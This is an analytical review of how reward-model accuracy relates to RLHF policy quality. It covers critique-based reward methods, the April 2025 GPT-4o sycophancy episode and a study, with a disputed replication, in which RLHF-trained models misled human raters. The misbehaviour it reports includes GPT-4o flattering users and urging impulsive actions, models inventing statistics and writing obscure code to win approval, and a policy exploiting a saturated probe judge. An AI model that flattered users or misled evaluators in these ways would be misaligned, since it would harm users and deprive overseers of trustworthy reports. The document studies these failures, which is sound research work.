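A reward model can harm training by scoring a bad response above the best one. Less obviously, it can also do harm by giving a common bad response a middling score. The policy can then drift towards that response and stall there, even though the reward model still ranks the best response first.

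Shang and colleagues' modified accuracy measure, harm-aware accuracy, counts a benchmark item as correct when

highest score among the inferior responses < max(score of the chosen response, V),

where V is the policy's average reward on that prompt. Estimating V requires samples from the policy, but this costs far less than a training run.

In the three-response example, V is 0.37 for the reward model that is wrong at the bottom. Its only error is scoring C, at 0.1, above B. Because 0.1 is below V, harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the error, and the model gets 3 out of 3. The model that is wrong at the top scores B at 1, well above its V of 0.63, so its error still counts and it stays at 2 out of 3. Harm-aware accuracy therefore separates the two reward models, which ordinary accuracy couldn't do. But it also gives the narrow model 3 out of 3, because it still doesn't measure how far apart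 the scores are.

In training runs, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to items with unlikely responses did not consistently help. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse.

Part of the difficulty may be that rankings contain little information. A label that ranks A above B doesn't show whether B is nearly as good or useless, which determines whether an error involving B matters. Raters could provide this information by marking how much better one response is than the other, as they do for HelpSteer3, or by describing the responses' faults.

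The theorem guarantees that errors on unlikely responses are harmless only if those responses start below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A rare response that the reward model greatly overrates can therefore be harmless early in training but dominate the policy's outputs later. Overoptimisation often follows this pattern, which is hard to predict from a measure calculated on the starting policy.

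More detailed feedback can be harmful too. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, where a constraint might be starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could learn only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. Partial credit can be better if the policy almost never satisfies both constraints at the start, because an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Labels that award points for separate qualities are therefore not automatically better rewards, even though they are more informative.

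### The same reward model under different recipes

*Nemotron-Cascade* (NVIDIA, December 2025) compared four reward models, all built on Qwen2.5 and trained on the same 82,000 preference pairs. Their scores on the first RewardBench were close: 92.0 for the 7B model, 93.2 for 14B, 93.6 for 32B and 95.2 for 72B. The 72B model trained the best policy on ArenaHard, but RewardBench rank did not determine the other results. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that score differences above 90 are no longer very informative about the policy.

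The policy trained with the 7B reward model, which gave longer answers, scored substantially lower on ArenaHard when the graders controlled for length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model changed coding scores by less than a point. A rise in benchmark score from 92 to 95 does not predict which of these changes will occur.

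NVIDIA also trained the same policy with the same 7B reward model using different methods. The reward model's accuracy is identical across these runs, so any difference in the results must come from the training method or from chance.

| Training recipe with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, each token weighted equally | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
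| KL penalty, each response weighted equally | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, plus reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Reward shaping normalises the scores within each group and then squeezes them to between −1 and 1, so that a single extreme score can't dominate. Together, the changes nearly tripled the number of useful training steps and raised the ArenaHard score by 4.2 points. Shaping slightly lowered the style-controlled score, so some of the gain came from style.

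With the 72B reward model and a different policy, training was stable without these measures, and the results were similar or slightly better. Measures that a weak reward model needs may therefore be unnecessary for a strong one. If a developer compares two sets of labels under a single recipe, the result may depend on which reward model the recipe suits. Testing each reward model under both a plain and a stabilised recipe would show how much the recipe affects the comparison.

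The choice of prompts had a similar effect. NVIDIA found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often destabilized training or made it collapse. Including mathematics prompts, where the reward model was unreliable, lowered the policy's AIME 2025 score by 2%.

### A less accurate judge that trained a better policy

The widest gap between accuracy and training results comes from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), which trained a policy to answer science questions, each with its own rubric of weighted criteria. A judge marked which criteria a response met, and the weighted total was the reward. Only the judge changed between runs, which all used GRPO with the same settings and started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

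Most of the judges were probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed. Each probe predicted whether GPT-4o would label a response as meeting a criterion. The researchers also tested an ordinary generative judge, which writes its verdict as text. They measured accuracy as macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of responses, and they also used GPT-4o to grade the trained policies on 100 held-out questions.

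| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Score of the trained policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| *None (starting policy)* | – | 0.232 (0.170 to 0.301) |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490 to 0.631) |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573 to 0.708) |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514 to 0.659) |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432 to 0.575) |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 (0.523 to 0.662) |

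The most accurate judge trained the worst of the five policies. Even the 8B generative judge, by far the least accurate on the fixed responses, trained a better policy. The intervals account only for the choice of test questions, and each judge trained just one policy, with the same random seed, so another run could change the order. The improvement over the starting policy is clear, though. In a blind comparison, a member of the research team preferred the 1.7B probe's policy on 72 of 100 questions and the starting policy on 6.

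Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's scores had saturated. They examined eight groups of four responses per judge at step 800, the checkpoint used for the final results. The 8B probe scored every response above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. The 1.7B probe's average reward was 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.032. The generative judge's average was 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.102.

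Saturation fits Razin and colleagues' theory, but it is not a complete explanation. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even differences of 0.0005 can have a large effect on training. The problem may be that such small differences were mostly noise. The saturation could also be a result of the bad training rather than its cause, since a policy that had learned to exploit the 8B probe would get near-perfect rewards for everything. One response from the policy trained with this probe repeated fragments of chat formatting and scored 0 with GPT-4o. Measurements from early in training would help separate these explanations, because saturation that was present from the start could not have resulted from the policy learning to exploit the probe.

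The accuracies in the table also come from different probes than the ones used in training. Xie and colleagues fitted the training probes separately, on 450 responses instead of 2,000. The 8B model's probe takes more internal activations as input, so the smaller sample may have hurt it more.

Accuracy on the fixed responses also overstates how well a probe handles unfamiliar ones. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741, even though no model had been trained against the probe.

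## Human critiques followed through to policy training

Raters usually have a reason for preferring one response to another, but a preference label doesn't record it. Lai and colleagues' experiment suggested that a reward model can be accurate for bad reasons and then ruin a policy trained with it, so it makes sense to collect raters' reasons and train on them too. NVIDIA has published a large set of these reasons, and three later projects used it to train reward models and then policies.

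### How NVIDIA collected the reasons

The data come in two parts that share the same prompts and responses. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words on each response. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters compared the two responses on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero and justified their score in 10 to 50 words.

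The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and 17 language models wrote the responses. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared the responses. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. They could search the web but couldn't use language models, whereas Skywork's raters could consult AI assistants.

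Three to five people rated each pair independently. NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to one another and averaged them, but dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. Agreement on the remaining 40,476 pairs was 0.89, measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones.

NVIDIA's raters surely did much better than chance, but the kappa of 0.89 is weak evidence of it because it describes the data after NVIDIA had removed the disagreements. If three raters chose their scores at random, and only the pairs on which all three scores fell within 2 points of one another were kept, about 28% of the pairs would remain and their weighted kappa would be 0.83.

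NVIDIA gave the longer critiques a more practical check by passing them to other people, who edited the responses to fix the faults described and summarised their changes. A language model then compared each summary with the critiques, and NVIDIA excluded from the editing data any critique the editor had apparently ignored. Early in the project, editors often made the changes they personally thought necessary, and NVIDIA had some of that work redone. An edit shows that someone could act on a critique, but the critique may still have been wrong.

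### Right choices with bad reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example in which a user wants advertisements for a stress-relief game called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. Human raters preferred response B because A used hashtags, exceeded 100 characters and never named the product. They also noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the raters' four points, including that A exceeded the limit. o3-mini made none of them and credited B for its emojis and for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters".

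A model choosing between two responses can easily be right for bad reasons, because even a guess is right half the time. A mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correct mathematics answers with invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3 pairs, however, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human rater's main arguments, so some may have been sound but different.

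Training that rewards only the verdict seems to make the reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the share of human reasons that a reward model recovered fell from 25% to 21% after such training. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different measure in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the match with human criteria fell from 30.2% to 27.4%. This kind of training gives a model no extra reward for checking a response carefully if a superficial cue leads to the same verdict.

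### Three ways to reward better reasons

All three projects train a generative reward model with GRPO and give it extra reward when its reasons resemble a human's. They differ in how they measure the resemblance and in what they do with preference pairs that have no human critique.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a method that later work calls **RC-GRPO**. A language model splits each human critique into separate points and matches them one-to-one with the reward model's reasons. The score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose a human gave four reasons and the reward model lists five. If the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If only its last two match, the score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. A wrong verdict sets the reward to zero. Without that rule, the reward model learned to give verdicts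 that contradicted its own reasons.

**RM-NLHF**, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus if the critique also matches the human's core arguments closely enough. Applying the bonus only to pairs with human critiques gave worse results than using no bonus. The researchers therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed.

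RM-NLHF also tested whether a language model could grade critiques without any human text to compare them with. On a small sample of 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it compared each critique's core arguments with a human's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, improved less, from 73% to 92%.

**EnGRICH** (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) turns human critiques into checklists. A rubric generator learns from the critiques to write one to five keypoints, such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong", for any pair of responses. A verifier then marks how the reward model's critique handles each keypoint. The generator continues training on pairs without human critiques, where it earns reward if its keypoints favour critiques that reached the correct verdict.

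EnGRICH also uses the marked checklist when all eight of the reward model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict. These attempts all get the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. EnGRICH then shows the reward model one failed critique with its marked keypoints, but not the right answer, and lets it try again. If the new attempt is correct, it replaces the failed one in training.

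### Keypoint-F1

The verifier gives each keypoint one of three marks. If the keypoint is that B's multiplication is wrong, a critique that states this gets a match. One that only calls B "less detailed" gets a missing, and one that calls the multiplication correct gets an incorrect. With m matches, u missing keypoints and e incorrect ones,

keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

This is the harmonic mean of precision, m/(m + e), and recall, m/(m + u + e). An incorrect keypoint lowers the score more than a missing one. For example, a critique with three matches, one missing keypoint and one incorrect one scores 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If it had left out the incorrect statement, it would have two missing keypoints and score 6/8, or 0.75.

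The reward for a correct verdict is 1 plus half the keypoint-F1, so this critique would get 1.33. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0, no matter how good the critique is.

Keypoint-F1 can miss invented faults because its precision counts only errors about the listed keypoints. A critique that covers all five correctly and then adds ten imaginary problems still scores 1. CriticGPT tended to report problems that didn't exist, which would have lowered its keypoint-F1 score only slightly unless those reports contradicted a keypoint or led to the wrong verdict. RM-NLHF's measure does penalise unmatched core arguments, and RC-GRPO's penalises unmatched reasons that come before a matching one.

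### The comparison on seven benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained reward models with each method on 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 with human critiques and 48,000 had labels only. The seven benchmarks include HelpSteer3's validation set, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and two tests of creative writing.

| Training method | Average with Gemma3-12B | Average with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
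| *None (original model)* | 63.10 | 62.91 |
| Imitation of the human critiques | 65.20 | 61.41 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 67.44 | 65.93 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 65.86 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 66.25 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 69.22 |

With Gemma3-12B, only one of the four ways of using human critiques, EnGRICH, improved on outcome-only training. It scored 2.9 points higher, and its lead held on all seven benchmarks with both base models. The other methods that reward reasons scored within a point of outcome-only training.

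Li and colleagues report no repeated seeds or confidence intervals for these averages. Judging from the benchmark sizes, the choice of test items alone gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.5 points, and variation between seeds would add to that. EnGRICH's lead is well beyond this error, but the differences among the other three GRPO methods are not.

The comparison also puts RC-GRPO at a disadvantage. It needs a human critique for every pair, so it trained on only 12,000 pairs, while outcome-only GRPO trained on all 60,000. RC-GRPO still came within a point of outcome-only GRPO, which might count in its favour. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compared the two methods on the same data, RC-GRPO averaged 84.6 over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and outcome-only GRPO averaged 80.3.

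In EnGRICH's ablations with Gemma, the average fell to 67.4, the same as outcome-only training, when the keypoints applied only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. It fell to 66.7 when the rubric generator got no further training after its initial training on those critiques. So the critiques were of little use on their own pairs, and the gain came from applying their criteria to the other 48,000. MetaRM also extends human critiques to unlabelled pairs, but it produces only a number, which doesn't identify which point the reward model missed.

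### Varying the number of critiques

A more direct test of the critiques kept all 60,000 pairs and their labels fixed and gave EnGRICH 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. Benchmark scores and critique quality both rose with the number of critiques, and even 3,000 brought a gain. Few experiments on feedback quality isolate one ingredient this well, since the improvement can't come from extra preference data.

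It could still come partly from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model that converts the human critiques into reference keypoints and marks the practice critiques the verifier learns from. With zero human critiques, EnGRICH also loses this help, and both the rubric generator and the verifier start untrained. Going from 0 to 3,000 critiques therefore adds both human judgement and a strong teacher model. An experimental arm in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote keypoints directly from the responses would separate the two effects.

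There is reason to think such an arm would do fairly well. Chen and colleagues trained their reward model with criteria and verdicts written by a large Qwen model, keeping only the evaluations whose final choice agreed with the preference label. Compared with outcome-only training, this raised the average over two benchmarks from 78.3 to 79.7. It also raised the match with human criteria on HelpSteer3 from 27.4% to 35.3%, although no human critique served as a training target.

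### From reward model to policy

Li and colleagues then used four of the Gemma-based reward models to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 100 steps each on HelpSteer3 prompts. For every prompt, the policy generated eight responses, the reward model compared them in a knockout tournament, and each response's final rank determined its reward. The policy was not given the critiques, so better reasons in them could help it only by improving the reward model's verdicts.

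| Reward model | Benchmark average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (starting policy)* | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

EnGRICH's policy came first on all three tests. The other three policies improved on two of the tests but ended below the starting policy on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. A developer who looked only at reward-model benchmarks would not have expected this drop, because all four had gained several points there over the original Gemma.

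However, the three falls are small, at 4, 6 and 7 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and EnGRICH's gain is 12 prompts. If training changed the result on 8% of the prompts, or about 43, the net change would have a standard error of 6 or 7 prompts. None of the falls is distinguishable from no change, and even EnGRICH's gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues again report one run per reward model, without intervals.

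The benchmark ranking didn't fully match the policy ranking either. RM-NLHF scored slightly below outcome-only training on the benchmarks, but its policy did better on IFEval and Arena-Hard. The benchmark averages were only 0.23 points apart, so a reversal is unsurprising. On creative writing, outcome-only training accounts for about 4 of the 6.2 points that EnGRICH's policy gained, so human critiques and the rest of EnGRICH's method added at most 2.2.

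Both earlier methods had looked better in their own papers. RC-GRPO's policy scored 69.1 on Arena-Hard's creative writing, against 62.0 for outcome-only training, with confidence intervals well apart. On the hard prompts it scored 21.2 against 19.1, with overlapping intervals. In Li and colleagues' rerun, RC-GRPO's policy was 0.3 points behind on creative writing. This may be because the training set was smaller or because the starting policy had already been through a full round of instruction training. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so an independent group would need to repeat all of these comparisons.

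### What the three tests measure

**IFEval** tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. The strict version counts a prompt as passed only if the response follows every instruction in it. The score doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but a dull or false answer can still get full marks.

In **AlpacaEval 2**, an LLM judge compares the policy's responses with fixed answers from another model. The score is a win rate, and the length-controlled version adjusts it statistically for the judge's bias toward longer answers. *HelpSteer3* describes the benchmark's prompts as easy.

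**Arena-Hard** works in a similar way with more difficult prompts. For version 2's hard prompts, the judge writes its own answer first, then compares the policy's response with one from o3-mini in both orders. Li and colleagues tested their policies only on its creative-writing prompts, so their results don't show how the training affected answers to hard technical questions. In both tests a language model picks the winner, and nobody asked people to compare the policies.

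LLM judges have biases that can be mistaken for progress. They can favour whichever response comes first, which is why Arena-Hard uses both orders. They can also favour longer responses, and this bias is harder to remove. The best policy that Chen and colleagues trained raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 47.7%, a gain of 14.2 points. With length controlled, the gain was less than half as large, at 5.9 points. Chen and colleagues reasonably take this remaining gain as a sign of better quality.

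LLM judges favour their own text and that of models trained to answer like them, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes of GPT-4. The choice of judge can therefore change the size of a result. On Arena-Hard v2, RM-NLHF's policy beat one from outcome-only training by 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, by 17 with GPT-5.1, and by between 5 and 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. All four judges favoured RM-NLHF's policy, and its responses were also shorter, so the direction of the result looks sound.

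### Why the judge must be independent of the reward

If a judge has the same preferences as the reward model, it will report an improvement whenever the policy learns to satisfy those preferences. The more the two models' preferences overlap, the less evidence the judge's ratings add beyond the increase in reward. Li and colleagues avoided the most obvious overlap by using GPT-5.5 to judge policies trained with Gemma-based reward models.

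In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at Vanguard, an investment company, trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric. During training, a language model scored each new rewrite against the rubric, and the reward combined that score with a measure of whether the search had found the answer.

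The rubric score was bound to rise, so Bansal and colleagues didn't use it as evidence of success. Instead, they had another model answer each question from the documents the search returned. Two judge models, which the paper describes as coming from other families, graded the answers from 1 to 10. The judges saw the correct answer but not the rubric.

Both judges gave higher grades to all three policies trained with the rubric than to the policy trained on search results alone. They disagreed about which of the three was best, so their grades support using the rubric but not any particular weight for it. The improvement was small, about a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale.

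Different model families can still share biases, since they learn from much of the same text. Here both judges had correct answers to go on, while a judge of creative writing has to rely on taste. Bansal and colleagues could also measure search quality without a judge, by counting the questions for which an answer appeared among the top three documents. That share was 71.9% after training on search results alone and 74.0% with the best rubric-based reward.

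## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a new signal that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The update had added a reward signal based on users' ratings, and the users who tried it before release had liked it.

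When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports this exchange. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also reported more serious behaviour, saying the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

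### What the update changed

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many small changes to training separately, combine them in one model, and evaluate that model for release. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour.

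The April update changed ChatGPT's memory (what it retains from earlier conversations), the freshness of the data and the use of user feedback, among other things. It added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users who click these buttons rate a single answer, whereas a preference pair compares two. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks. A policy trained with such a model can learn from any difference between two answers to the same prompt, including whether they agree with the user.

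Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan has more reason to enjoy praise for it than a paid rater who is judging an answer about a stranger's plan.

### Four checks before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
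| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidates |
| Expert spot checks | Long conversations with staff who know how the model should behave | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B tests | A small number of users get the new model, and OpenAI compares ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users preferred it and returned more often |

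None of the offline evaluations used for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B test involved real users, but it was not independent of the training, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the updated model had been trained to get better ratings of this kind. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias.

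Return visits are a more independent measure, though flattery could raise them too. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A rise in usage is therefore weak evidence that an update is good for people. The finding doesn't show that heavy use was harmful, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

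Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the updated model validated users and prolonged conversations too much. Three employees told them that this team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's post suggests.

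OpenAI had to weigh this warning against good results on nearly everything it could measure. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a commentary also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert is more sympathetic because AI researchers make most of their progress by trusting measurements over impressions.

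### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't explain what that signal was or how it combined the rewards. The simplest arrangement would be a weighted average,

reward = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs,

where w is the weight on the new signal. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer's lead is then 0.4(1 − w) − 0.6w, or 0.4 − w. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, and training reaches the exact optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the results are as follows:

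| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer's lead | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 73% |

At a weight of 0.3, the policy gives a flattering answer more than a quarter of the time, even though the combined reward is still highest for the frank answer.

A signal's nominal weight can also understate its influence, which depends on how much its scores vary between answers as well as on the weight. A thumbs signal with a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has slightly more effect than a primary signal with a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

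Several harmless-looking changes can add up in the same way. Suppose three changes each reduce the frank answer's lead by 0.15. Any one alone would raise the share of flattering answers from 2% to 8%, which a team might miss or accept in return for other gains. All three would raise it to 62%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

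### How much of the blame belongs to the thumbs

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The New York Times gives the most definite account, reporting that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

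OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o, a model from late March known internally as GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic. GG came before the update that introduced the additional thumbs reward, so that reward can't have been the only cause. User feedback may still have contributed in another form, because OpenAI's shorter statement describes thumbs data as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

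Neither OpenAI post gives the weights on the rewards, the number of ratings, the size of the A/B test, or a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. The posts also don't describe a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward. OpenAI tested each change alone, which can miss problems that appear only when changes are combined. To find those problems, the company would have to remove one change at a time from the finished recipe and train again.

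It is also unclear how many users were worse off. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not be typical, and Lambert suggests the new model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI withdrew it because it broke the company's rules for good behaviour, a problem that the average rating in an A/B test could not have revealed.

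### The rollback and later tests

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and to run early trials of some updates with volunteers. Whether testers should have this much power depends partly on how often they object to updates that would have turned out well, which OpenAI hasn't reported.

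A tester can check for basic sycophancy without an answer key by submitting the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the marks. If the essay gets a higher mark as the user's own work, the model is flattering the user, whatever mark the essay deserves. This test would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

The New York Times investigation reports that OpenAI sped up work on its sycophancy tests after the episode, and that GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. Their tests concerned people in crisis, so the results are weaker evidence about everyday flattery.

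Some users found GPT-5 cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company was still targeting daily use, a measure on which the sycophantic update had done well.

### The 2024 experiment with misled raters

OpenAI's A/B test couldn't separate answers that were better from answers that people merely liked more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had tried to separate them using two tasks with known answers. They trained small models from 2023 with PPO, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which.

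In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on human judgements of similar arguments.

In the second, the model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The training reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. A program counted as actually correct only if it passed all the tests for the problem, 34 on average.

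| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

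People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the second row, the raters were less accurate than chance, although they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

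The trained models made their errors harder to find. One invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Their incorrect programs became more tangled but passed every test the raters wrote. In a control run that rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to 482 tokens each. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about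 98% of questions. Because the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward only by arguing better.

They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the Arena-based reward. In the original setup, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs suggests it wasn't the only cause. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't improve, but the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must partly explain why accuracy no longer fell.

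They did not repeat the human study, the other reading reward or the programming training. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and the policy had only 384 tokens for its program, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. The original researchers replied that restricting the information was realistic, because people who review answers in practice often can't check a long source either.

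The human results are still useful evidence of what can happen when feedback doesn't reflect the errors that matter. They are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would normally give the reward model the text. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has happened in real products, but through feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid annotators.

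### Llama 4 and the pull of style

Public votes on Chatbot Arena are the other common way to find out what people think of a finished model, and the Berkeley experiment on reward models used them as its final measure. They share a weakness with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is that the person judging the response also wrote the prompt.

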